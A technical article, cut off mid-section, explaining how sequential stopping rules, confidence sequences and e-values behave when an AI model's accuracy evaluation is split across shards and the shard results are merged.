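# Merging sequential estimates from separate shards: do stopping-rule and confidence guarantees survive in distributed AI evaluation?

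## What do a stopping rule and a confidence set promise on a single machine?

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator usually asks it a set of questions, scores each answer, and reports the mean score with a margin of error. Large question sets take a lot of machine time, so evaluators often split the work into shards that run separately, each with its own questions or its own machine. Each shard may stop as soon as its own results look precise enough, and a coordinator (a program or a person) then merges the shard results into one score.

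Sequential analysis, a branch of statistics that Abraham Wald, Herbert Robbins and others launched in the 1940s, studies how to decide from the results so far whether to collect more data. The main difficulty appears even on one machine. The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance, and it can be badly wrong when the results determine when sampling stops. If the individual runs have no valid guarantee, merging them is unlikely to supply one.

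### The running example and its target mean

An evaluator has a bank of 20,000 right-or-wrong questions, split into eight shards of 2,500, and collects 250 answers from each shard, 2,000 in all. The model's true accuracy is 0.70, and the evaluator accepts a 5% error rate (α = 0.05). For now, one machine runs the whole evaluation and draws its questions at random from the whole bank.

"True accuracy" here means the target mean, θ, which is the average score the evaluator wants to estimate. The same 2,000 answers can be used to estimate more than one such average. One is the average over the bank itself. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, a machine that worked through all 20,000 questions would leave no uncertainty about this average. Another is the average over a wider population from which the bank is only a sample, such as all the algebra problems that a certain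 kind of examiner might set. For that average, working through the whole bank would still leave a margin of about 0.006 either way.

Both versions get more complicated when the model's answers vary by chance, as language models' answers usually do. If p_j is the probability that the model answers question j correctly, the target mean for the bank is the average of the 20,000 values p_j. One pass through the bank no longer gives this mean exactly, because it samples only one answer to each question.

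In the example, θ is this bank average, 0.70, and the machine may draw the same question twice. Each answer is then an independent observation with mean 0.70 and variance 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, regardless of how much of the variation comes from the choice of question or from randomness in the model's answers. Most real evaluations draw without repeats. For a fixed bank, this shrinks the margin at 2,000 answers by at most about 5%, but the answers are no longer independent, because a run of right answers leaves slightly fewer questions that the model would get right. Sequential methods that assume independence need to be adjusted for this.

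### Coverage, and what repeated looks do to it

The coverage of a confidence set is the probability that it contains the true value. For a sample of n answers, with n fixed in advance, the usual 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. In the example, its half-width is about 0.020. Replacing the estimated variance with 1/4, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, gives a half-width of 0.022.

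Even this interval has 95% coverage only in the limit of large samples. Glynn (2019), in *Sequential Stopping for Parallel Monte Carlo*, warns that coverage can be arbitrarily bad at any particular sample size. For example, a model with accuracy 0.999 answers 100 questions without a mistake about 90% of the time. The sample variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes the true accuracy. At accuracy 0.70 and 2,000 answers, the approximation is very good, so the loss of coverage in that example comes from looking more than once.

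The 95% guarantee applies to one look at one sample size. If the evaluator computes the interval at 1,000 answers and again at 2,000, the chance that at least one of the two misses θ is about 8.3%. With ten evenly spaced looks, it is about 19%. With no limit on the number of looks, a miss is certain, because the running mean will eventually stray more than 1.96 standard errors from θ. Repeated looking is a problem only when the evaluator stops because of what a look showed, since the run then tends to end when chance has pushed the estimate unusually far from θ.

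Statisticians have long complained about researchers checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the complaint to William Feller, who in 1940 noticed the practice in research on extra-sensory perception. The complaints have not changed behaviour much. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists cited in the paper, 56% admitted to doing it.

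Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, measured how repeated looks inflate false positives in a setting close to AI evaluation. The simulation compared systems with no true difference in score, computed an ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the difference after every batch, and stopped whenever the lower end rose above zero. Every such stop is a false positive, and this happened in 16.38% of 10,000 runs, against the 2.5% that a single planned look would give (half of 5%, because only errors in one direction count). The size of the inflation depends on the schedule of looks, and more looks would increase it. Over the same horizon, a method designed for continual inspection produced no false positives in 10,000 runs. This suggests that its intervals were wider than these data required, since it almost never used its 5% error allowance.

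### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Hait's rule depended on where the interval lay. A fixed-width procedure instead continues until the interval reaches a half-width d chosen in advance, and that depends mainly on how spread out the scores are. Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins built the classic version in 1965. As Mukhopadhyay and Datta (1996), in *On Sequential Fixed-Width Confidence Intervals for the Mean and Second-Order Expansions*, state it, the evaluator takes a small starting sample, then adds one observation at a time, and stops at the first n for which

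$$n \ge \frac{a^2\,(S_n^2 + 1/n)}{d^2},$$

where $S_n^2$ is the sample variance so far and a = 1.96 for 95% coverage. The reported interval is the sample mean plus or minus d.

An evaluator who knew the variance σ² could compute the required sample size, C = a²σ²/d², which is about 2,017 answers when σ² = 0.21 and d = 0.02. The Chow–Robbins rule replaces σ² with a running estimate plus a small extra term, 1/n, which guards against what Glynn calls early termination. At accuracy 0.70, the first five answers are all right 17% of the time, which gives a sample variance of zero. Without the extra term, a rule that started checking at five answers would then stop immediately. With it, no run can stop before answer 98, whatever the scores.

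Chow and Robbins proved that as d shrinks to zero, the ratio of the actual stopping time to C tends to 1 and the coverage tends to 95%. The coverage result depends on the stopping-time result. When d is small, the variance estimate stabilizes long before the run ends, so the sample size varies little relative to C and the interval behaves much like one with a planned n.

The limit theorem does not establish how small d must be, and the follow-up results are not much more helpful. For general distributions, Mukhopadhyay and Datta report earlier bounds under which the coverage error shrinks a little more slowly than the square root of d, with no usable constant. Their own procedure improves the error to order d², but it relies on a cruder inequality and needs about σ²/(αd²) observations, which in the example means 10,500 answers instead of 2,017.

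The sample variance of right-or-wrong scores is determined by their sample mean, so a lucky streak raises the estimate, lowers the apparent variance and ends sampling early. The effect is small when the true accuracy is 0.70 and d = 0.02, since a running accuracy of 0.71 ends sampling only about 40 answers early out of 2,000. It is much larger when accuracy is close to 1. With a true accuracy of 0.97, the same d and a small starting sample, about 5% of runs open with 98 right answers, stop there and give 1.00 ± 0.02, which excludes 0.97. Another 4.4% contain a single early wrong answer, stop at answer 139 and give an interval whose lower end is 0.973. These two outcomes alone bring the coverage below 91%.

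Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues designed a fixed-width rule for proportions that uses the minimax estimate of accuracy, instead of the raw one, to decide when to stop. The minimax estimate shrinks the raw accuracy towards one half, so the estimated variance is no longer zero when the first answers are all correct.

Whether adaptive stopping is worthwhile depends on how much the evaluator knows about the variance. *Sequential Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Normal Distribution* (Stein and Wald, 1947) proved that, for normal data with known variance, no sequential procedure has a lower worst-case expected number of observations than the ordinary planned sample. Scores between 0 and 1 have bounded variance, so a planned sample of 2,401 answers achieves d = 0.02 at any accuracy, under the normal approximation. Adaptive stopping cuts that by 16%, to 2,017, at accuracy 0.70. At accuracy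 0.97 the same formula gives only about 280, but coverage there is poor, as shown above.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The other remedy leaves the stopping rule alone and changes the interval. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one per sample size, with

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

An ordinary confidence interval contains θ with probability at least 1 − α for each n separately. A confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee, that with probability at least 1 − α its intervals contain θ for all n. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the two guarantees differ only in whether "for all n" is inside the probability. If α = 0.05, then on average at most one run in twenty will ever produce an interval that misses θ, even if the evaluator checks the interval after each answer and stops at any moment. Statisticians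 call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

Donald Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, and Paulson (1969) commented on the "new types" two years later in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the idea then remained a niche topic until about 2017. Many modern methods come from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018), which gives intervals that hold at every finite sample size without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

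A filtration is the record of the information available at each moment. On one machine, it is usually the list of scores so far, though it can also include other data, such as the time each answer took. A stopping time is a random sample size for which the decision to halt after n answers uses only the information in the filtration at that point. For example, "halt when the running accuracy first passes 0.75" defines a stopping time, but "halt one answer before the first mistake" does not, because it requires knowing the next score.

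An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a sequence $E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$ whose value at any stopping time is an e-value. Ramdas and colleagues explain both through betting. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, before each answer, buys a bet that is fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. The sceptic's wealth is an e-process, and large wealth is evidence against the hypothesis.

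For instance, suppose the hypothesis is that accuracy is 0.60 and the sceptic bets that it is 0.70. Each right answer multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.70/0.60, about 1.167, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If accuracy is 0.60, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.167 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1, so the sceptic gains nothing on average. If it is 0.70, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0216 per answer on average, and at that rate the wealth reaches 20 after about 140 answers.

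Jean Ville showed in 1939 how rarely a true hypothesis lets the sceptic get rich. In its modern form, Ville's inequality reads

$$P(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

whenever the hypothesis is true. With α = 0.05, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The reason is short. Let the sceptic quit on first reaching 20. Quitting then is a stopping time, so the expected wealth on quitting is at most 1. If the sceptic got to 20 with probability above 1/20, that expectation would exceed 1.

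Now run one e-process for every candidate value m of the target mean, all on the same answers, and after n answers keep the candidates whose process stands below 1/α:

$$C_n = \{m : E_n(m) < 1/\alpha\}.$$

The true value θ is one of the candidates, and it drops out at some n only if its own e-process reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to α. So with probability at least 1 − α, θ stays in every $C_n$, which makes the sets a confidence sequence. Testing infinitely many candidates at once requires no correction, because only the test of the true value can exclude it.

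### The normal-mixture interval

A standard choice of e-process for bounded scores gives an interval in closed form. Write $S_n(m)$ for the sum of the first n scores minus nm. Hoeffding's lemma implies that for scores between 0 and 1 with mean m, and for any fixed number λ, the process

$$\exp\{\lambda S_n(m) - \lambda^2 n/8\}$$

starts at 1 and does not grow on average. Here λ sets the direction and the size of the bet. The best λ depends on the unknown θ, so the method of mixtures spreads the starting money over all values of λ according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4/ρ, where ρ is a tuning constant. The average is again an e-process:

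$$E_n(m) = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n+\rho}}\;\exp\left\{\frac{2\,S_n(m)^2}{n+\rho}\right\}.$$

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for the distance between m and the sample mean gives the half-width

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{(n+\rho)\,\log\frac{n+\rho}{\rho\,\alpha^2}}.$$

Hait uses the same formula for differences that range from −1 to 1, where it gives an interval twice as wide. Howard and colleagues measure ρ in units of variance instead of observations, so the value 500 used below would be 125 in their notation.

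For n = 2,000, ρ = 500 and α = 0.05, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2,500/(500 × 0.0025) = 2,000, whose logarithm is 7.60. The square root of 2,500 × 7.60 is about 138, and dividing by 4,000 gives a half-width of 0.034. If the sample accuracy is 0.70, the interval runs from 0.666 to 0.734. With the same worst-case variance, the interval for a single planned look has a half-width of 0.022 and runs from 0.678 to 0.722.

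| Answers so far | Half-width, single planned look | Half-width, normal mixture (ρ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.062 | 0.139 |
| 500 | 0.044 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 4,800 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

The confidence sequence therefore needs about 4,800 answers to match the planned interval's precision at 2,000. In exchange, the evaluator can check the results as often as desired and stop for any reason. Suppose the evaluator only wants to know whether the model's accuracy exceeds 0.65. If the running accuracy is near 0.70, the sequence's lower bound passes 0.65 after about 1,050 answers, and the evaluator can stop there with the guarantee intact. This particular sequence has no advantage when precision is the only aim, because its half-width depends only on the number of answers. The evaluator can calculate in advance when it will reach a given half-width,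 and a planned sample reaches the same half-width with fewer answers.

The choice of ρ has only a small effect on the half-width here. Under Howard and colleagues' rule, ρ = 500 suits a sample of about 4,100 answers. Tuning for 2,000 answers would lower ρ to about 244 and reduce the half-width at that sample size only from 0.0345 to 0.0339. The evaluator still has to choose ρ before seeing the data.

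Assuming the worst-case variance is a more serious source of waste. At accuracy 0.70 the true variance is 0.21 and the assumed one is 0.25, which makes the interval about 9% wider. At accuracy 0.99 the interval is about five times as wide as the spread of the scores warrants. Substituting the sample variance without further adjustment is not safe. When Howard and colleagues tried it on simulated right-or-wrong data with a success rate of 0.01, the sequence missed the true mean too often. Their empirical-Bernstein sequence, which estimates the variance from the data and widens the interval enough to allow for error in that estimate, kept its guarantee and stayed much narrower than the worst-case version. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers sequences whose width follows the variance as an ordinary interval's does, but whose guarantee is also,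 like an ordinary interval's, a large-sample one.

Glynn observes that practitioners of Monte Carlo simulation avoid methods with uniform error bounds because these methods assume limits on the data that cannot be confirmed from the data. This objection is fair for simulation in general, but it has little force for test scores, which the evaluator defines to lie between 0 and 1.

The guarantee also extends beyond stopping times. Howard and colleagues prove that a confidence sequence covers θ with probability at least 1 − α at any random sample size, including one chosen in hindsight. An evaluator could finish the run and then report the most favorable interval from the log. The coverage guarantee would still hold, because with probability at least 1 − α all the intervals contain θ simultaneously.

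The value of an e-process is guaranteed to be an e-value only at a stopping time, not at a peak picked out afterwards. The e-process for the true mean starts at 1, so its highest value over a run is never below 1 and is usually above it. The expected value of that peak therefore exceeds 1, which is too high for an e-value. By Ville's inequality, the peak still reaches 1/α with probability at most α, which is all that a confidence sequence needs. But multiplying e-values from separate shards relies on their expected values, so each shard must have halted at a stopping time.

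## Can fixed-precision runs on separate shards be averaged without losing coverage?

Merging is easiest when the evaluator fixes the size of every shard in advance. If eight machines collect 250 answers each, the average of the eight shard accuracies equals the accuracy over all 2,000 answers, and the usual confidence interval for 2,000 answers applies. Statisticians call this approach divide-and-conquer.

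Splitting data across shards can make more complicated estimates less accurate. *Distributed sequential method for analyzing massive data* (Wang and Chang, 2018) fitted regressions on separate shards and averaged the coefficients. With 500 observations in all, the total squared error rose from 0.043 with two shards to 0.248 with twenty. With 2,000 observations, it rose only from 0.010 to 0.012. These errors match the textbook formula for a regression with 20 coefficients. Splitting 500 observations into twenty shards leaves 25 in each, which is barely enough to fit that many coefficients. A mean score has only one coefficient, so splitting doesn't increase its error in this way.

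Merging is harder when each shard applies its own stopping rule. The shard sizes are then random and depend on the answers, so it is not obvious how to weight the shard means or what interval to put around the result. In what follows, each of the eight machines draws its questions at random from the whole bank, so every shard has the same target mean, 0.70.

### Wang and Chang's procedure

Wang and Chang's method is for linear regression, but for a plain mean it takes a simple form. Let M be the number of shards, d the half-width wanted for the merged interval, and a = 1.96. The evaluator picks a local constant $\tilde a_j$ for each shard so that the squares add up to the square of the global constant:

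$$\tilde a_1^2 + \tilde a_2^2 + \dots + \tilde a_M^2 = a^2.$$

Each shard then runs the Chow–Robbins rule with its own constant in place of a, without communicating with the others. When all of them have stopped, at sizes $N_1, \dots, N_M$ with total N, the coordinator weights each shard mean by its share of the answers, $N_j/N$, and reports the weighted average plus or minus d. For a plain mean, the weighted average is the total number of right answers divided by the total number of answers.

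With eight equal constants, each $\tilde a_j$ is 1.96/√8, or 0.693. At d = 0.02 and a variance of 0.21, the sample-size formula $\tilde a_j^2\sigma^2/d^2$ gives about 252 answers per shard and 2,017 in all, the same total as for one machine. A shard's own interval, its mean plus or minus 0.02, covers the true accuracy only about 51% of the time, because 0.02 is 0.693 standard errors at that sample size. The merged interval has the same half-width but covers the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

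The low local coverage applies to an interval with a half-width of 0.02. The stopping condition depends only on the ratio of $\tilde a_j$ to d, so the same shard could instead report a 95% interval with a half-width of 0.02 × √8, about 0.057. Each shard is therefore running an ordinary fixed-width procedure with a loose target, and averaging eight of them narrows the interval by a factor of √8, back to 0.02. If every shard ran until its own 95% interval had a half-width of 0.02, the evaluation would use about 16,000 answers and the merged half-width would be 0.007.

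The extra 1/n term in the Chow–Robbins rule adds about 1/σ² answers to each run, or nearly five at accuracy 0.70. Eight machines add these answers eight times instead of once, which raises the expected total from about 2,022 answers to about 2,054. Shard sizes vary around 257 answers with a standard deviation of about 13, and the last of the eight shards typically stops near answer 276. If all the machines run at the same speed, the evaluation finishes about seven times sooner than on one machine.

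### Why the merged interval reaches 95%

Wang and Chang prove that as d shrinks to zero with the number of shards fixed, the total sample size and its expected value, each divided by a²σ²/d², tend to 1, and the coverage of the merged interval tends to 95%. The proof for a mean has four steps.

1. As d shrinks, the size $N_j$ of each shard approaches $\tilde a_j^2\sigma^2/d^2$, just as on a single machine. Adding the shards gives a total close to a²σ²/d², because the squared constants add up to a².
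2. The mean of each stopped shard then has a roughly normal distribution around θ with variance σ²/$N_j$, as it would for a planned sample.
3. The shards are independent, so the variance of the weighted average is the sum of $(N_j/N)^2\,\sigma^2/N_j$ over the shards. This simplifies to σ²/N.
4. By the first step, σ²/N is close to d²/a². The half-width d is therefore close to 1.96 standard errors of the merged estimate, which gives 95% coverage.

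The third step assumes that the shards are independent. If the shard means tend to err in the same direction, the variance of their average is larger than σ²/N and the interval is too narrow. Wang and Chang's shards draw from one shared pool without replacement, and the proof treats them as independent because each observation goes to only one shard. For a fixed bank of questions, independence is a close approximation when the shards use a small part of the bank.

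The result also depends on all shards having the same true mean θ. The weights $N_j/N$ are random and depend on the answers, but the weighted average is still centred on θ in the limit because every shard mean is centred on θ and the weights add up to 1. If the true means differed, the average would be centred on a point that depends on how long each shard ran. The last two steps also assume that all shards have the same variance. This holds automatically for right-or-wrong scores with a common mean, but may not hold for graded scores.

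The theorem does not cover an evaluator who keeps d fixed and keeps adding machines. With 40 shards, the formula gives each one only about 50 answers, which is too few for a stable variance estimate. Each shard must have enough answers on its own, however many there are in total.

A shard can also run out of questions before it reaches the target precision. At a half-width of 0.005, the formula gives 4,034 answers per shard, but a shard with its own questions has only 2,500. Wang and Chang had this problem with a data set on air pollution in Shanghai. At their tightest setting, the stopping condition was still not met after all 31,880 records, whether they used one machine or five.

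For scores between 0 and 1, the planned sample of 2,401 answers, at 301 per shard, can still be used. Wang and Chang argue that planned samples cannot replace their method, because no fixed sample size guarantees both the interval's width and its coverage when the variance is unknown. Their argument is true for regression with unbounded errors, but it does not rule out a planned sample for these bounded scores.

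### What the simulations found

Wang and Chang tested the method on simulated regressions with two and five coefficients, running each case 500 times on one, two or five machines. The confidence set for several coefficients is an ellipsoid, and d limits half the length of its longest axis. They compared the main version of the merged set, which combines the uncertainty of the separate shards, with a simplified version that pools the shards' data matrices first and is quicker to compute.

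| Coefficients | d | Machines | Average total observations | Coverage, main version | Coverage, simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 63.5 | 0.950 | |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 71.2 | 0.952 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 392.3 | 0.946 | |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 400.0 | 0.956 | 0.954 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 77.0 | 0.914 | |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 113.9 | 0.938 | 0.882 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 423.9 | 0.944 | |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 467.1 | 0.936 | 0.924 |

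The main version's coverage was between 0.930 and 0.960 in all 16 cases with more than one machine, and averaged 0.944. That average is slightly below the target, by more than chance would explain, but the single machine averaged only 0.939. The shortfall comes from the usual small-sample error of fixed-width rules, not from merging.

The weakest case has five coefficients, five machines and d = 0.5. It took 113.9 observations, 48% more than the single machine, and the simplified set covered the true coefficients in only 88.2% of runs. The limit formula gives about 66 observations, or 13 per shard, which is very few for estimating five coefficients. Each shard ran about 10 observations past that number. At d = 0.2 the excess was about 11 per shard, so each additional machine appears to add a roughly fixed number of extra observations, which matters less as the shards get longer.

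The failure of the simplified set has no direct counterpart for an average score, because the two versions of the set are identical when there is only one coefficient. The fixed overhead per shard does have a counterpart, which is the five extra answers that the 1/n term adds.

The preprint's sample-size formula for regression contains an error. Wang and Chang define the factor μ as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing the spread of the input variables, but it has to be the reciprocal of that eigenvalue. In the two-coefficient simulation the eigenvalue is 0.382, so the formula as written gives about 9 observations at d = 0.5, whereas the simulation took 63.5. Using the reciprocal gives 5.99/(0.25 × 0.382) = 62.7, and parts of the proof also use the reciprocal. For a plain mean, μ equals 1 under either definition, so the calculations above do not change.

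Wang and Chang also had each shard select its most informative observations instead of drawing them at random. This reduced the sample size in the two-coefficient case at d = 0.5 to about 28 observations on two machines, with coverage of 0.932. Such selection works for regression coefficients because they describe a relationship that holds across all the observations, but it would not work for a plain average score. The average would estimate accuracy on the selected questions, which may differ from accuracy on the full question bank.

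### Why the weights should follow the sample sizes

Equal weighting, which a coordinator might prefer for eight equal machines, goes wrong under a simple stopping rule. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.5, and each shard runs one question, stops if the answer is right, and runs one more if it is wrong.

Half of the shards stop after one question with a mean of 1. A quarter get the first question wrong and the second right, for a mean of 0.5. The remaining quarter get both wrong, for a mean of 0. The expected shard mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625. Adding more shards does not help, because the equal-weight average of their means converges to 0.625.

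Weighting by size gives a different limit. A shard produces 0.75 right answers on average from an average of 1.5 questions, and the ratio of the two is 0.5. This is an instance of Wald's identity, which holds for independent observations with mean θ and any stopping time N with a finite expected value:

$$E[X_1 + \dots + X_N] = \theta\,E[N].$$

The identity holds because the decision to ask question i depends only on the answers before it. Whatever those answers were, the answer to question i still has mean θ, so each question a shard asks adds θ to its total on average. A shard that stops on a lucky streak has too high a mean, but it has few answers, so dividing the combined total by the combined number of questions gives it little weight.

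Some bias remains with a finite number of shards because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. In the toy example, the size-weighted average has an expected value of 0.625 with one shard, 0.5625 with two and 0.514 with eight. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of shards.

In the running example, lucky streaks also end shards early, which biases each shard mean upwards by about 0.0015. An equal-weight average keeps all of that bias, while weighting shards by size cuts it to about 0.0002. Both figures are small compared with a half-width of 0.02. But with 40 shards of about 55 answers each, the bias of the equal-weight average grows to about 0.006, more than half a standard error.

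The choice of weights matters more when accuracy is close to 1. With a true accuracy of 0.97, and eight shards and d = 0.02 as before, the 1/n term prevents any shard from stopping before answer 35, but 34% of shards stop there with a perfect score. An equal-weight average of many such shards would converge to the expected shard mean of 0.977, while the size-weighted average would converge to 0.97.

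Size-weighted merging does better here than a single machine. On one machine, more than 9% of runs ended with an interval wholly above the true accuracy. With eight shards, this happens in about 1.3% of runs, because most of the shards must have lucky streaks at once to produce a misleading result. However, eight shards that must each collect at least 35 answers use about 420 answers on average, while the limit formula gives 280.

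Clinical trials that stop early because the treatment looked good tend to exaggerate its benefit, but excluding them from a pooled analysis can bias the estimate the other way. In the toy example, discarding every shard that stopped early leaves only the shards whose first answer was wrong. Their average is 0.25, which is biased in the opposite direction from the equally weighted average and by twice as much. If all the trials estimate the same effect, medical reviewers can remove most of the bias by keeping every trial and weighting each by the amount of information it collected. Evaluators should keep shards that finished suspiciously quickly for the same reason.

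### When size weights are inefficient

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Distributed sequential estimation procedures* (Chen, Wang and Chang, 2023) covers only homogeneous data, as Wang, Zhang and Chang point out in *Distributed Sequential Federated Estimation*. Their own version is for federated learning, in which sites such as hospitals analyse their own data and share only the results. The sites may record different variables and have different amounts of noise, but the coefficients of interest must be the same at every site.

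Wang and colleagues prove that size weights give the smallest variance when all sites have the same covariance matrix, and they derive other weights for sites that differ. For a single mean, these other weights reduce to the planned shares $\tilde a_j^2/a^2$, which are equal if the local constants are equal. Equal weights make sense here because a fixed-precision rule keeps a noisy shard running until it is about as precise as the others. Size weighting would give the noisy shard extra weight just because it needed more answers.

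For example, suppose all eight shards have a mean score of 0.5, but four record a single attempt at each question, with variance 0.25, and four record the average of five attempts, with variance 0.05. At d = 0.02, the rule stops the high-variance shards after about 300 questions and the low-variance shards after about 60. An equal-weight average has the intended 95% half-width of 0.02. Weighting by sample size gives each high-variance shard five times the weight of a low-variance one, which raises the 95% half-width to 0.024. If the coordinator still reports plus or minus 0.02, coverage falls to about 90%.

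The two published versions of the federated method treat this case differently. The earlier one, *Distributed sequential federated learning* (Wang, Zhang and Chang, 2023), defines the merged set to have half-width d and states that its coverage tends to 95%. The example shows that these cannot both be true when the variances are unequal. The accepted version changes the definition of μ, so coverage still tends to 95% but the set can be wider than planned. The sites still stop on their own, so the coordinator learns of the extra width only at the end.

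Size weights remove most of the stopping bias, while planned weights handle unequal variances. As d shrinks, the stopping bias shrinks like d² and soon becomes negligible beside the half-width, but the excess width from unequal variances stays at the same proportion, 20% in the example. Planned weights are therefore better when shards are long and their variances clearly differ. Size weights are safer when shards are short or accuracy is near 1. Right-or-wrong scores with a common mean have equal variances, so they don't need planned weights.

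The simulations of Wang and colleagues, which used logistic regressions on five sites with 200 runs per setting, fit this account. When the local constants were equal, the two weightings performed similarly. At the looser settings, the average error in the first coefficient was 0.10 for size weights and 0.09 for equal weights. When one site had 60% of the planned share, the errors were 0.10 and 0.13, because equal weights give the large site's more precise estimate too little weight. Across the eight settings with identical sites, the coverage of the size-weighted set ranged from 0.925 to 0.975, about what 200 runs would produce if the true coverage were 0.95.

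Unequal constants are useful when some shards are small. Wang and colleagues applied the method to 5.8 million Covid-19 records from 32 Mexican health sectors, which held between about 22,000 and 2.4 million records each. With random sampling at their tighter setting, they reduced the planned share of each of the four smallest sectors from 1/32 to 1/100. One of those sectors then needed 4,215 records instead of 14,715, and the total across all sectors hardly changed.

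The same application raises doubts about the common parameter. For some variables, the merged estimates are not close to those of a model fitted to all the data at once, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned. The coefficient for exposure to a diagnosed case is 0.06 in the full model, but their supplement gives 0.27 for the merged estimate under random sampling, with a standard error of about 0.01. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of that size. The effect of exposure, or the way it was recorded, may have differed between sectors. The full model may also have ignored differences in the sectors' overall infection rates, which the separate sector models account for. In either case, the precision of the merged estimate is a poor guide to how close it is to the full-data figure.

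### Estimating the variance from the spread between shards

In all these procedures, each shard estimates its own variance from its individual scores. This can be difficult when several questions share a passage of text, which makes answers within a shard correlated, or when the score is a median or another quantity without a simple variance formula. An alternative is to use only the shard results and measure how much they vary. If the shards are independent, this spread already reflects any correlation within them.

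This works well when the sample size is planned in advance. If $s_M$ is the standard deviation of the M shard means, the 95% interval is the overall mean plus or minus $t\,s_M/\sqrt{M}$, where t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight shards, t is 2.36, which is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because eight means give only a rough estimate of the spread.

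One stopping rule runs all the shards in step, recomputes this interval as the answers arrive, and stops every shard when the half-width falls to d. Glynn and Jing Dong show that the coverage of this rule does not tend to 95% as d shrinks. The validity result in Glynn and Whitt's earlier paper, *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Stochastic Simulations* (1992), requires a variance estimate that converges to the true variance as the run continues. A spread calculated from eight shard means does not meet this condition, because longer runs make each mean more precise but do not increase the number of means.

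The stopping time therefore remains random even in the limit. The run tends to stop when the eight means happen to agree, and their agreement carries no information about whether their average is near θ. Stopping early leaves the average with a larger standard error than the half-width d allows for. The average need not be biased, unlike in the toy example, but its error exceeds d too often.

Dong and Glynn work out the size of the effect by treating each shard's running total as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The average of the shards and the spread between them are then independent processes. If the rule stops when $r\,s_M/\sqrt{M}$ first falls below d, the number of answers per shard at that point is approximately

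$$\frac{r^2\sigma^2}{M(M-1)\,d^2}\;\chi^2_{M-3},$$

where σ² is the long-run variance of one shard's scores and $\chi^2_{M-3}$ is a chi-squared variable, the sum of M − 3 squared standard normal variables. The error of the overall mean, divided by its estimated standard error at stopping, follows a t distribution with M − 3 degrees of freedom, stretched by the factor $\sqrt{(M-1)/(M-3)}$. Continual checking thus costs two degrees of freedom and adds a stretch. To restore 95% coverage, the evaluator uses the multiplier

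$$r = \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M-3}}\;t_{M-3}.$$

With eight shards, this is √(7/5) × 2.57, or about 3.04 instead of 2.36. The table gives the figures for other numbers of shards. Its last column is the average total number of answers under the corrected rule, for d = 0.02 and a variance of 0.21.

| Shards | Multiplier for a planned sample | Coverage if the run stops on it | Corrected multiplier | Average total answers |
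|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 68% | 22.0 | 84,800 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 81% | 6.09 | 9,700 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 90% | 3.04 | 3,470 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 94% | 2.23 | 2,340 |

With eight shards, ignoring the correction raises the error rate from 5% to about 10%. The corrected rule needs about 70% more answers than a rule that uses the variance within shards, and its running time is hard to predict. One run in ten would stop before about 1,120 total answers, and one in ten would continue past 6,400. With 20 shards, most of this penalty disappears.

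The correction requires at least four shards. With two, the running means cross repeatedly, and the spread is zero at each crossing, so the rule stops almost at once. With three, the means repeatedly come arbitrarily close together without ever coinciding, and the result is the same. With four or more, the spread does not keep returning to near zero on the scale that matters, although with exactly four the multiplier of 22 makes the rule impractical.

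*A new approach to sequential stopping for stochastic simulation* (Dong, Glynn and Zhu, 2018) presents the method for problems where the variance is hard to estimate. The variance of an ordinary accuracy score with independent questions is not hard to estimate, and the within-shard rule reaches the same half-width with about 2,054 answers. The between-shard rule also requires more coordination, because the coordinator has to compare all the shards at equal sample sizes throughout the run and stop them together, whereas under Wang and Chang's procedure each machine can work alone and report once.

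## Can anytime-valid evidence from separate shards be multiplied?

The coverage of averaged fixed-precision runs approaches 95% only as the shards get longer, so 95% coverage isn't guaranteed when a shard stops after 35 answers. An e-process has a guarantee that holds at every sample size. If the shards are independent and share one target mean, a coordinator can multiply their e-values and keep that guarantee, whatever stopping rule each shard used.

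As before, all eight shards draw their questions from the whole bank, and the answers in one shard are independent of the answers in another.

### The product rule

For each candidate value m of the target mean, shard k runs an e-process against the hypothesis that its mean is m. It halts at a stopping time that depends only on its own record, and it reports the value $E_k(m)$ of the e-process at that point. The coordinator multiplies the eight values:

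$$E(m) = E_1(m)\times E_2(m)\times\dots\times E_8(m).$$

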